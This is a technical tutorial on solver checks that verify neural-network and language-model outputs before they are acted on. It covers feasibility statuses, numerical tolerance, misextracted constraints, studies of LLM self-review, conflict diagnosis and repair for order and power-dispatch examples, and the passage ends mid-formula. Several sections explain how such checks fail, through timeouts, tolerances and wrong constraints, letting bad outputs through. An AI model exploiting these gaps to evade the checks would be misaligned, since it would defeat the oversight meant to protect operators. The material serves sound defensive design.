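# Solver checks on neural-network outputs before they are acted on: feasibility, conflict diagnosis and repair

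## What a solver check is and what its answers mean

In a solver check, a program tests a neural network's output against a list of constraints before anyone acts on the output. The output may be an order plan for a warehouse, a setting for a power generator, a software assistant's request to move money, or a set of requirements that a language model has extracted from a document. A constraint is a condition that a decision must meet, written in a form that a program can test, such as "the transfer is at most 500" rather than "take care with large transfers". A solver is a program that finds values meeting a set of constraints or proves that none exist.

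In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on combining language models with solvers, Szeider (2026) describes the basic principle as having the model propose a candidate and the solver check it. The model produces the candidate quickly but without any guarantee. The system carries out the candidate if it passes; otherwise, it can block it, explain which constraints conflict, or return it to the model for another attempt. Szeider argues that an unreliable generator can become dependable because a bad guess then only wastes time. *Soteria* (2026), a recent example, checks software assistants' plans before the first step runs and rejects any that may violate a policy.

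All this assumes that somebody has the right constraints. The first weakness of solvers on Szeider's list is that a person must state the problem formally, and requirements get lost in the process. Almost nobody can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, even though anyone can describe one. Language models can now translate ordinary language into constraints or logic, which is called formalisation. An extracted constraint, meaning one that a model has taken from text, may be wrong, missing or misapplied. The central question about these systems is what the check still guarantees when that happens.

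### Testing one answer and searching for any answer

People easily confuse checking whether a given output meets the constraints with checking whether any solution exists. The first usually takes little computation, since the program puts the proposed values into each constraint and evaluates it. The second may need a long search.

In graph colouring, checking a solution is easier than finding one. The task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, checked proposed colourings with a single loop over the links. Finding a colouring is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

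A system needs only the evaluation when the network's output gives every value, as a complete order plan does. It needs the search when the network leaves some values open, for example by choosing which generators to switch on but not how much power each should produce. It also needs the search when the output is a list of requirements and the system must check whether anything could satisfy them all.

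Checking a finished plan still requires a search if the plan has branches, because it can unfold in many ways. To show that no run of the plan breaks a rule, a program has the solver search for a run that does. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the plan passes. When writing the code around the solver, it is easy to get this backwards and treat "no solution exists" as a failure.

### Three kinds of solver problem

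A linear program is a problem of finding the best values under linear constraints, such as the lowest fuel cost at which two generators, each limited to 80 megawatts, can together supply 100 megawatts. A mixed-integer program adds variables that must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries needed to deliver 100 pallets when each lorry carries 12. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles logical formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as "if the payment exceeds 500, a manager has approved it".

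Small changes in the constraints can make the search much harder. According to a tutorial on arithmetic in Z3, a widely used SMT solver, linear constraints over real numbers can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. If the variables must be whole numbers, the problem becomes NP-complete. If the constraints also multiply unknown whole numbers together, the general problem is undecidable, so no program can settle every case. Szeider notes that a correct but naive formulation can also run orders of magnitude slower than an expert's, and that adding one constraint can cut solving time from days to seconds.

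### The possible answers

The feasible set contains all decisions that meet every constraint, and if it is empty, the problem is infeasible. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for giving problems to SMT solvers, defines three answers. "Sat" means the solver has found values that satisfy all the formulas, "unsat" means it has established that no such values exist, and "unknown" means the search was inconclusive. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the SMT solver cvc5, gives two causes of "unknown". The solving method may be incomplete for that class of problem, or the run may have hit a time or memory limit. After "unsat", a solver can return a conflicting subset of the formulas, and some solvers can also produce a proof that a separate program can check.

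Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs can return a wider range of answers. *Optimization Status Codes*, in the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, lists seventeen, including optimal, infeasible, unbounded, time limit and numerical difficulties. "Unbounded" is the easiest to misread. It means the solver has found a direction in which the objective (the cost or profit it is optimising) can improve without limit, which often points to a missing constraint. It does not establish that a feasible solution exists, and to check that, Gurobi advises setting the objective to zero and solving again. A combined status, "infeasible or unbounded", means the solver has not determined which of the two holds.

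A safety check must reject an output when the solver returns "unknown", because the solver has not proved whether the output breaks the rules. A program that blocks a plan only if the solver finds a violation will let the plan through when the solver runs out of time, so the program should instead pass a plan only if the solver proves there is no violation. SMT-LIB also allows a solver to return values after "unknown" as well as after "sat", but those values are only required to satisfy the formulas after "sat". Software that reads the values without checking the status can therefore act on a decision that breaks the rules.

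A solver that hits its time limit may still have found a feasible solution without proving it optimal. The program can then check that solution against the constraints and use it.

Some of the outputs a check refuses are fine. One remedy is abstention, in which the check passes the case to a person instead of deciding. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into rules for assistants' actions, describes erring toward refusal as "the fail-safe direction". That is true for a payment or a booking, where doing nothing is usually harmless, but not for a command to shut down an overheating pump. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when the check refuses.

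### Numerical tolerance

Most solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs compute with rounded numbers and accept a constraint as met if the error is small enough, so "feasible" means only that the constraints are met to within a small tolerance. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, from the documentation of the optimisation toolkit JuMP, explains that a solver implements 2x = 1 as |2x − 1| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. In one of its examples, x must be at least zero and also equal to −0.00000001. No number satisfies both constraints, but the open-source solver HiGHS reports the problem as feasible at its default setting. In another example, HiGHS accepts 1.000001 as a whole number.

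Errors of this size rarely matter for money, but they can matter when a constraint contains a very large coefficient. In an example from Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, an on-off switch y must be 0 or 1, and a flow x can be at most 1,000,000 times y. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, which allows a flow of 9.999 through a switch that should be off. Two solvers can also disagree about whether a problem near the boundary is feasible, and JuMP's documentation treats such disagreements as expected behaviour rather than bugs.

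The practical defence is to recheck the returned solution against the original constraints, which JuMP can do with a single command, and to set critical limits slightly tighter than the real ones. Rewriting the problem in sensible units also helps.

### When the constraints themselves may be wrong

Let E be the feasible set under the extracted constraints, and let T be the feasible set under the true constraints, which are those the contract, policy or equipment actually imposes. The solver works only with E, so acting on whatever it accepts is safe if E ⊆ T.

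If E is too large, the check passes bad outputs, which are decisions in E but not in T (false acceptances). If E is too small, the check blocks good outputs, which are in T but not in E (false rejections).

Suppose a company's policy caps transfers at 500, but a language model extracts the cap as 5,000. An assistant proposes a transfer of 900. The solver correctly finds that 900 is at most 5,000, and the transfer goes out. A better solver would give the same answer, because the error is in the extracted cap. If the model had read the cap as 50, E would lie inside T and the check would be safe, but it would block a legitimate transfer of 300.

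Other extraction errors can also change E. A missing constraint can only enlarge it, an invented one can only shrink it, and a misapplied one can add some cases while removing others. If the cap of 500 covers personal accounts but the model applies it to business accounts, the check will block a proper business payment of 900 and pass an improper personal payment of the same amount.

"Infeasible" means only that E is empty. If the policy also sets a minimum transfer of 60, and the model misreads it as 600 but reads the cap of 500 correctly, no amount satisfies both constraints. The solver then reports infeasibility, even though the policy allows every payment from 60 to 500. A solver can also identify the two conflicting constraints, which at least shows a person where to look. The opposite error gives no such signal. If the true minimum is 600 and the true cap is 500, but the model misreads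 the cap as 5,000, the solver finds payments from 600 to 5,000 feasible, although the policy permits none.

A solver could in principle test whether E lies inside T by searching for a decision that meets the extracted constraints but breaks a true one. But this requires a formal version of T, and anyone who had one would use it for the check in the first place. A solver can still compare two formal versions of the same rules. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of tool-using assistants, compares a set of checks with a separate model of the domain. It uses an SMT solver to search for sequences of actions, up to a fixed length, that comply with one but violate the other. Any sequence it finds is a disagreement that somebody has to resolve. Finding none is weaker evidence, because both versions can contain the same misreading.

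T is also not always easy to specify. CP-Bench is a collection of 101 constraint problems in ordinary language, each with a reference model. Before testing an agent on it, Szeider's group clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 of the reference models. The problems were mostly textbook puzzles, which lack the vagueness of a contract.

### Why not let the model check itself

A language model can review its own output, which would avoid the work of formalisation. Stechly and colleagues tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on problems whose answers a simple program can check. The tasks were Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring; and Blocksworld, a planning problem about restacking blocks, which they also ran in a "Mystery" version with disguised names. The model proposed an answer and was then asked in a separate prompt whether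 the answer was correct. If it replied yes, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the model tried again with its own criticism and the full history, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the reviewing model with an external checker that was always right.

Percentage of 100 problems solved in each task:

| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
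| One answer, no review | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Model reviews itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| External checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| External checker names first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, external checker selects | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |

Self-review lowered the score in three of the four tasks, mostly because the model rejected correct answers. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers and went on to produce worse ones. False acceptances matter more for a safety check, and in Blocksworld the model approved 64 of 345 faulty plans. The paper concludes that the content of the feedback made little difference and that most of the gain came from having a reliable checker and enough guesses. The table largely supports this, except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87.

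Asking the model to reason step by step before giving a verdict raised the accuracy of its verdicts in Game of 24 from 87% to 99%, but took 17 times as much output. With this change, the full loop solved 32% of the Game of 24 puzzles, still short of the 38% solved with an external checker, and none of the graph-colouring problems.

Later work reports better results from self-review. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its plan one action at a time, checking whether the conditions for each action held and writing out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when five reviews voted on each plan. With a true checker in the same loop, it reached 91.5%. On problems with up to seven blocks, accuracy was 79.5% with a single self-review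 per plan and 92.7% with the true checker. In a separate test, a prompt without the step-by-step procedure produced almost no gain.

Both studies used older models, so their error rates are not good estimates for current ones. The kind of error is more informative. In the experiments of Bohnet and colleagues, the most frequent mistake was approving invalid plans, while valid plans were very rarely rejected. A reviewer like this can greatly improve the average quality of plans and still be a poor final check before they are acted on, because its remaining mistakes are the ones that check is supposed to catch. An external checker avoids this weakness if its constraints are correct.

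Bohnet and colleagues object that this condition rarely holds, and that assuming a perfect checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. The objection is fair. In Blocksworld the rules come with the problem, so E and T are the same set, but a purchasing contract or refund policy is written in prose. If a language model translates that prose into constraints, what counts as correct again depends on a fallible model.

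## An order plan that cannot be met: finding the conflict and measuring it

Suppose a company can meet its demand with either of two products, x and y. A language model has read the sales forecast, the supplier contracts and the budget, and has extracted four constraints:

- demand: x + y ≥ 200
- x cap: x ≤ 120
- y cap: y ≤ 50
- budget: 10x + 20y ≤ 1,800, in dollars

Orders cannot be negative, so x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 as well.

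A neural network proposes ordering 120 units of x and 80 of y. The plan meets the demand, but it exceeds the y cap by 30 and costs 2,800 dollars, so the check blocks it. The network then proposes 200 units of x and none of y, which exceeds the x cap and the budget. It could keep proposing plans that fail the check indefinitely, because no plan meets all the constraints.

Each failed plan breaks different constraints, so the failures do not show where the underlying conflict lies. Andersen (2013), in *How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important*, similarly warns users of linear programming software against relying on which constraints a solver's returned values break when a problem is infeasible. The algorithms now in common use return fairly arbitrary values in that case.

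Gurobi's support pages suggest asking two other questions: which constraints conflict, and what change would make the problem feasible.

### Proving a conflict by addition

An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but the rest can if any one is removed. One IIS in the order problem is {demand, x cap, y cap}. Adding the two caps gives x + y ≤ 170, but demand requires at least 200. Without the x cap, the company could order 150 of x and 50 of y. Without the y cap, it could order 120 of x and 80 of y. Without the demand constraint, ordering zero of both would satisfy the caps.

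The budget causes a separate conflict, {demand, budget, y ≥ 0}. Multiplying the demand constraint by 10 gives 10x + 10y ≥ 2,000. Subtracting this from the budget constraint leaves 10y ≤ −200, so y would have to be −20 or less, which violates y ≥ 0. The budget is too small because 200 units cost at least 2,000 dollars, even if all are the cheaper product.

If bounds such as y ≥ 0 count as removable constraints, there is a third IIS, {demand, x cap, budget}. Multiplying demand by 20 and subtracting the budget gives 10x ≥ 2,200, so x would have to be at least 220. This set is irreducible only because, without the x cap, the company could order 220 of x and −20 of y. Negative orders are impossible, so it makes sense to keep both lower bounds fixed, which leaves exactly two IISs, {demand, x cap, y cap} and {demand, budget}. Bounds are still worth checking because Gurobi gives every variable a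 lower bound of zero unless the user changes it, and a bound nobody wrote down can cause a conflict.

### Why such a proof always exists

All these proofs have the same form. We write every constraint with "≥", multiply each one by a nonnegative number, and add the results. If the variables cancel and leave a false statement such as 0 ≥ 30, the constraints conflict. In symbols, if the constraints are aᵢ·v ≥ bᵢ, where v is the list of variables, then multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 prove infeasibility when Σλᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σλᵢbᵢ > 0. Such a list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. For {demand, x cap, y cap}, the multipliers are all 1 and the sum is 0 ≥ 30. For {demand, budget, y ≥ 0}, they are 10, 1 and 10, and the sum is 0 ≥ 200.

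According to Farkas' lemma, a linear program is infeasible exactly when a certificate exists. To see why an infeasible problem must have one, eliminate x from the order problem. The lower limits on x are 200 − y, from demand, and 0. The upper limits are 120, from the x cap, and 180 − 2y, from the budget. A suitable x exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit. Comparing them in pairs gives conditions on y alone:

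- demand and x cap: y ≥ 80
- demand and budget: y ≤ −20
- x ≥ 0 and budget: y ≤ 90

The remaining pair gives 0 ≤ 120, which is always true. The original limits on y were 0 and 50. When we compare each lower limit on y with each upper limit, three of the comparisons are false: 80 ≤ 50, 0 ≤ −20 and 80 ≤ −20. They correspond to the three IISs above.

Each comparison adds positive multiples of two inequalities, so any false statement at the end is a weighted sum of the original constraints and therefore a certificate of infeasibility. If all the final comparisons were true, we could work backwards, choosing a value for y and then for x, so an infeasible problem always produces at least one false statement. The same elimination works with more variables, but the number of comparisons can grow very quickly. Solvers instead get their certificates from calculations they already do.

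Anyone can check a certificate by multiplying and adding, without trusting the solver that produced it. *Retrieving infeasibility certificates*, in the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, says the solver provides a certificate whenever it declares that a problem without whole-number variables is infeasible. MOSEK can also print a report of the constraints with nonzero multipliers, as its *Debugging infeasibility* page describes. Those constraints conflict, but they may include some that an IIS would leave out. For example, adding the two certificates above gives 0 ≥ 230, which is a valid proof of infeasibility but involves all four constraints.

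A certificate can also rule out a proposed repair. Andersen explains that the problem stays infeasible as long as the old certificate still gives a contradiction. If the supplier raises the y cap from 50 to 70, the sum for {demand, x cap, y cap} becomes 0 ≥ 10, which is still false. Raising the cap to 80 removes that contradiction but leaves the budget conflict.

Clearing every known certificate may still leave the plan infeasible. Suppose the company raises the y cap to 80 and the budget to 2,000 dollars. Both sums become 0 ≥ 0, but the x cap now forces the company to buy 80 units of y, and the cheapest plan that meets the demand costs 2,800 dollars. The conflict is now {demand, x cap, budget}. Repair is therefore usually a loop of finding an IIS, fixing it and solving again. SAS's manual *The Linear Programming Solver* warns that the loop can end in different versions of the problem depending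 on which limits the user relaxes.

### Searching for an IIS

The deletion filter drops each constraint in turn and has a solver test whether the rest is feasible. If it is, the filter puts the constraint back. Otherwise, the constraint stays out for good. With the bounds fixed, testing the order problem's constraints in opposite orders gives different results:

| Step | Demand first | Budget first |
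|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop demand: feasible, put it back | Drop budget: infeasible, leave it out |
| 2 | Drop x cap: infeasible, leave it out | Drop y cap: feasible, put it back |
| 3 | Drop y cap: infeasible, leave it out | Drop x cap: feasible, put it back |
| 4 | Drop budget: feasible, put it back | Drop demand: feasible, put it back |
| Result | {demand, budget} | {demand, x cap, y cap} |

Both results are correct. The filter puts a constraint back when it finds that the other constraints remaining at that point are feasible together. Every other constraint in the final set is one of these, so removing the constraint that was put back makes the final set feasible too.

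In *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, a tutorial on these methods, Chinneck (2007) explains that the filter finds the IIS whose first member comes latest in the test order. Demand belongs to both IISs here, so in the first column the next member determines which one it finds. Constraints near the front of the list therefore tend to drop out of the diagnosis. A buyer who saw only {demand, budget} might raise the budget to 2,000 dollars and be surprised that the problem was still infeasible.

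The additive method starts with an empty set and adds constraints until the set becomes infeasible. The last constraint added must belong to a conflict, so the method keeps it and starts again from the top of the list. With the order demand, x cap, y cap, budget, the set first becomes infeasible when the y cap is added. Starting again with the y cap, it becomes infeasible when the x cap is added. Starting with both caps, it becomes infeasible when demand is added. The result is {demand, x cap, y cap}, and the method never reaches the budget. The deletion filter, given the same order, returned {demand, budget}. Chinneck points out that the additive method can need far fewer tests when a small conflict is early in the list. He also suggests using it to find a first infeasible set, then shrinking that set with the deletion filter.

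QuickXplain, an algorithm by Ulrich Junker, splits the list of constraints in half. It keeps the first half in place while it searches the second half for members of a conflict. It then keeps only the members it has found and searches the first half for the rest. It splits each half again in the same way until it is testing single constraints. In the order problem, the first half is demand and the x cap, and the second half is the y cap and the budget. Demand and both caps conflict without the budget, so the algorithm discards the budget and keeps the y cap. It then finds that the conflict also needs both constraints from the first half. The gain is larger on long lists. For example, if the first 500 of 1,000 constraints conflict, one test discards the other 500.

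### Finding every conflict, or the smallest

Finding one IIS may not reveal the others, so a reviewer may want to see them all. This is not always practical, because the number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*).

Some methods for enumerating conflicts also look for correction sets, sets of constraints whose removal makes the problem feasible. The order problem has three minimal correction sets: {demand}, {x cap, budget} and {y cap, budget}. Every IIS must share a constraint with every correction set, because otherwise removing the correction set would leave the whole IIS in place and the problem would still be infeasible.

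A program can use this to find a smallest IIS. It keeps a list of known correction sets, chooses as few constraints as possible that include a member of each, and uses the solver to check whether the chosen constraints conflict. If they do, no smaller conflict exists. If they don't, the program adds every further constraint it can while keeping the set feasible, and the constraints left out form a new correction set for the list. With {demand} and {y cap, budget} on the list, it might choose {demand, budget}, which is the smallest IIS.

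Fischetti (2026) notes in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* that finding a smallest IIS is NP-hard even for linear programs. A smallest IIS may not be worth the extra computation. Fischetti reports that Lera-Leri and colleagues compared smallest IISs with those the commercial solver CPLEX returned for auction and scheduling problems. The smallest IIS was smaller by more than two constraints in only 7% of cases, and finding it took roughly 10,000 times as long.

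### Whole numbers and rounding

A mixed-integer program can be infeasible without having a Farkas certificate. For example, if a supplier sells only in lots of 30, nobody can buy exactly 100 units. Without the whole-number requirement, the problem has a solution, 3⅓ lots, so no weighted sum of its linear constraints can produce a contradiction.

Whole-number variables make diagnosis much slower. The Fields Institute talk abstract *Can an infeasible MIP solve itself?* describes the typical approach as brute force, using deletion filters and similar methods. For a linear program, each test is quick because the problem barely differs from the previous one. Chinneck explains that with whole-number variables, each test can require a full search, and some searches never finish. If a test runs out of time, his deletion filter keeps the constraint and labels it "dubious". The remaining constraints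 still conflict, but some may play no part in the conflict.

Solvers also let users accept a conflicting set that may not be minimal. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* explains that if the search stops early, the solver returns the smallest conflicting set it has found and indicates whether that set is minimal. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a release of the open-source solver SCIP, introduces an IIS finder based on the additive and deletion methods. One option leaves the bounds alone, and another gives up the guarantee of irreducibility for a potentially faster answer.

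Rounding can make the diagnosis wrong. In one test problem, Gurobi and SCIP reported that a set of 118 constraints, bounds and whole-number requirements was infeasible. Fischetti constructed values, some as large as 10²⁴, that satisfy all 118 exactly. The set is infeasible with the decimal coefficients in the original file, but storing numbers such as 1.0585 in binary changed them slightly, which allowed a solution. In another problem, four elements conflict in exact arithmetic only because a computer cannot store 0.9 exactly. If a tiny error is allowed, the smallest conflict has 23 elements.

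Purchasing plans rarely involve numbers of that size. When the result of a linear program matters, we can check it in exact fractions using the certificate.

### Conflicts in SMT solvers

After reporting "unsat", an SMT solver can return a conflicting subset of the constraints, called an unsatisfiable core. For the order problem, {demand, budget} is a core, but so is the full list of four constraints. Solvers often build the core from the formulas used in their proof, so a roundabout proof may add constraints that aren't necessary for the conflict.

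In 2016, *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* reported that no publicly available SMT solver produced minimal cores. The Z3 documentation update *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* explains that Z3 does not minimise cores by default but can do so with extra computation. A user can also minimise a core with the deletion filter, which only needs to know whether each smaller set is feasible. If the solver answers "unknown", the filter should put back the formula it just removed, as Chinneck's filter does after a time-out.

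The level of detail in the core also depends on how the program divides the constraints into formulas. If it combines both caps and the budget in one formula, the core can't show which of them contribute to the conflict. When a model has extracted the constraints from text, using a separate formula for each source sentence lets a reviewer see from the core which sentences are worth rereading.

### Measuring the gap with slack

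An IIS shows which constraints conflict but not by how much. To measure that, give each constraint a slack, the amount by which the plan may break it, and minimise the weighted total:

- minimise w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄
- demand: x + y + s₁ ≥ 200
- x cap: x − s₂ ≤ 120
- y cap: y − s₃ ≤ 50
- budget: 10x + 20y − s₄ ≤ 1,800

All the variables must be zero or more. The weights w₁ to w₄ set the penalty for each unit of slack. With all four equal to 1, the best plan is 120 of x and 30 of y. It costs exactly 1,800 dollars and falls 50 units short of demand, for a total slack of 50. One more unit of y would reduce the shortfall by 1 but add 20 dollars of overspending. Replacing a unit of y with two units of x would reduce the shortfall by 1 at no extra cost, but it would exceed the x cap by 2.

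If the budget is written in thousands of dollars, as 0.01x + 0.02y ≤ 1.8, and the weights stay at 1, an extra unit of y still reduces the shortfall by 1 but adds only 0.02 to the budget slack. The best plan becomes 120 of x and 50 of y. It falls 30 units short and overspends by 400 dollars (0.4 in the new units), for a total slack of 30.4.

Only the unit of the budget has changed. With equal weights, a missing unit of product counts as much as 1 dollar of overspending when the budget is in dollars, and as much as 1,000 dollars when it is in thousands of dollars. The answer changes at 20 dollars, the price of one unit of y. If avoiding a missing unit is worth more than that, the company should buy more y. Otherwise, it should accept the larger shortfall.

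The weights should therefore reflect the consequences of violating each constraint, such as the profit lost on a missing unit or the cost of extra credit. Dividing each slack by its constraint's limit would remove the units, but it would still assume that a 1% shortfall matters as much as a 1% overspend. In the order problem, this gives the shortfall of 50. A constraint that must hold, such as a legal limit, should have no slack. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes how to choose which constraints and bounds the solver may relax.

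The elastic filter uses the same calculation to find a conflict. It minimises total slack, removes the slack from every constraint that stretched, and repeats until the problem becomes infeasible. The constraints that have lost their slack then contain at least one IIS. The choice of unit can affect this diagnosis as well as the repair. With the budget in dollars, demand stretches in the first round. In the second, the best plan is 200 of x and none of y, which stretches the x cap by 80 and the budget by 200 dollars. Demand, the x cap and the budget cannot all hold, so the filter stops there. The x cap is superfluous because demand and the budget conflict without it. Chinneck advises running the deletion filter on the result. With the budget in thousands of dollars, demand and the budget both stretch in the first round, and the filter returns only {demand, budget}.

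### Other ways to measure a repair

Total slack is one of three measures that Gurobi offers. The others are the sum of the squared slacks and the number of broken constraints. A user can also minimise the largest slack by giving every constraint the same slack variable. With equal weights, the measures lead to quite different plans:

| Minimise | Budget in dollars | Budget in thousands of dollars |
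|---|---|---|
| Total slack | Demand short by 50 | Demand short by 30, budget over by 400 dollars |
| Sum of squares | Demand short by 39.9, x cap over by 20.0, budget over by 2 dollars | Demand short by 10, both caps over by 10, budget over by 700 dollars |
| Largest slack | Demand short by 32.3, x cap over by 32.3, budget over by 32.3 dollars | Demand short by 10, both caps over by 10, budget over by 700 dollars |
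| Number of broken constraints | Demand only, short by at least 50 | Demand only, short by at least 50 |

Minimising the sum of squared slacks or the largest slack spreads the violation over several constraints. That may suit soft targets, but it is awkward for supplier contracts, where a company would usually rather renegotiate one term than three.

Counting broken constraints avoids the problem of units but ignores how far each one is violated. Ordering nothing also breaks only the demand constraint, so by this measure it is as good as ordering 150 units. Gurobi can search for the cheapest plan among those with the best relaxation score, and here that search would return an empty order. Counting also needs an on-off variable for each constraint, which turns a linear program into a mixed-integer one. Gurobi links these variables to the slacks with a coefficient of 1,000,000, which is large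 enough that rounding errors can affect the result. Gurobi still recommends counting for large mixed-integer problems, because it takes less computation than finding an IIS.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, criticise repair methods that only minimise the change, because they neglect the original objective and give the decision-maker a single suggestion. Their system for planning delivery routes produces a range of compromises between route cost and broken constraints. In the order problem, a range like this is more useful to a manager than either of the two total-slack answers. It shows that above 1,800 dollars, every extra 20 dollars buys one more unit of y, until the budget reaches 2,200 dollars and the shortfall is 30. After that, more money does not reduce the shortfall unless a supplier raises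 a cap.

### Which figure is wrong?

Demand is the only constraint that belongs to both IISs, so dropping it alone resolves both conflicts. Finding the smallest set of constraints that includes at least one from every IIS is a standard problem, and SCIP comes with an example program for it. For the order problem, the program would return {demand}.

If exactly one constraint is wrong and the true problem is feasible, then the language model misread the demand. But the demand of 200 may be the one correct figure. Suppose the true y cap is 500 and the true budget is 18,000 dollars, and the model dropped the last zero from both. The company could then order 120 of x and 80 of y. Two errors are less likely than one if they are independent, but a bad scan or a misread table can easily cause both. The model may also have read everything correctly, and the company cannot afford what it needs.

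Neither an IIS nor a slack calculation can distinguish these cases, because both use only the extracted constraints. In *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis* (1997), Chinneck gave algorithms only the task of isolating the conflict and left explaining the error to "humans or artificially intelligent assistants". Language models now do some of the explaining. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues give a model a graph built from an IIS and have it write the explanation. This can make the conflict easier to understand, but only the source documents can show whether a figure was misread.

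The constraints that a solver reports as conflicting also depend on which ones the user treats as fixed. Gurobi suggests fixing the parts of a problem that a planner cannot change, so that the solver reports only constraints from the rest. In its example, a factory can make 10 units of a product today, but two customers want 8 and 5, and the solver reports the two customers' demands. That helps the planner, who can delay a delivery but cannot enlarge the factory. In the order problem, if a buyer fixes the caps and the budget, the solver can report only demand. If the model extracted the caps and the budget incorrectly, the solver's report will not include those errors. With extracted constraints, it is safer to fix only what does not depend on the extraction, such as x ≥ 0, and to treat every extracted figure as possibly wrong.

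The correction sets then suggest which figures to reread. Demand comes first, because an error there could explain the whole conflict. If the forecast does require 200 units, the true problem is feasible only if there is an error in the budget constraint, which also contains the two prices, and another in at least one of the caps. If those figures are correct too, the company has to change its plans or renegotiate.

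Blocking is the safer response until someone has checked. The extracted feasible set E is empty, so it lies inside the true feasible set T whatever T contains, and blocking every plan cannot cause a false acceptance. Relaxing demand to 150 removes that protection, because if the true demand is 200, the check will approve an order that leaves customers 50 units short. Conservative repair, which uses the strictest plausible value of an uncertain constraint, avoids that risk but cannot resolve the conflict, because tightening a constraint never adds a solution.

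## Power dispatch and robot motion: correcting a network's output against known limits

In the order problem, a language model read every limit from a document and may have misread any of them. The limits on a generator or a robot arm come from physics and engineering data. If a neural network's output breaks one of these limits, a program can replace it with a nearby output that meets all the constraints, rather than just block it.

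### Projection

Suppose two generators can produce at most 100 and 80 megawatts (MW) and must together supply exactly 150. A network proposes 95 and 60, which is 5 MW too much. Projection replaces this output with the nearest feasible one by solving a small optimisation problem:

- minimise (p₁ − 95)² + (p₂ − 60)²
- balance: p₁ + p₂ = 150
- limits: 0 ≤ p₁ ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ 80

If the first generator is cut by a and the second by 5 − a, the squared distance between the original and corrected outputs is a² + (5 − a)², which is smallest when a is 2.5. The corrected output is therefore 92.5 and 57.5.

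The solver has to handle the power balance and the generator limits together. Suppose two generators must supply 150 MW in total, and the first can produce at most 100 MW. If the network proposes 98 MW and 40 MW, the plan is 12 MW short. Adding 6 MW to each would push the first generator to 104 MW, and cutting it back to 100 MW would leave the plan 4 MW short. The nearest feasible plan is 100 MW and 50 MW.

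The nearest feasible output can cost more than another feasible one. If the first generator costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the second costs $50, running them at 92.5 and 57.5 megawatts costs $4,725 an hour, while running them at 100 and 50 megawatts would cost $4,500.

If demand rises to 190 MW, projection fails because the generators can supply only 180 MW, so no feasible dispatch exists. The balance and the two upper limits form an IIS, and the least total slack is 10 MW. The slack has to go on the balance, where it represents unserved demand, because relaxing a generator's limit in the model would not make the machine produce more. The operator must find the missing 10 MW elsewhere or disconnect customers.

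### Restoring feasibility on a real grid

The example ignores the wires. On an alternating-current (AC) grid, the power entering the network at each connection point, or bus, depends on the voltages at the buses around it:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Pᵢ is the net power at bus i, Vᵢ is the size of its voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which flows back and forth and helps maintain the voltage. AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that satisfy these equations and the limits on generators, voltages and lines. Its feasible set is not convex, so the average of two feasible settings can be infeasible, and projection becomes much harder.

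Networks can produce settings faster than a solver can, but those settings may break limits. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) introduced an early remedy, in which the network predicts some of the variables, the program solves the equations for the rest, and small gradient steps then reduce any violations of the limits. In the two-generator example, the network might predict 60 MW for the first generator, so the second must supply 90 MW to keep the balance. The gradient steps would then raise the first toward 70 MW and lower the second toward 80 MW.

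On a 57-bus grid, DC3 ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver. But in 3 of 100 test cases, its solution cost less than the solver's optimum, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations. The gradient steps are certain to converge if the constraints are linear, but the AC equations are nonlinear.

More recently, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, added a correction step to three existing networks. Their program takes the proposed settings as fixed and calculates the voltages and currents that would result. If these meet every limit, it accepts the settings. Otherwise, it combines the violations into a single score ψ, the square root of the sum of their squares, and adjusts the settings u:

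u ← u − ψ∇ψ / ‖∇ψ‖²

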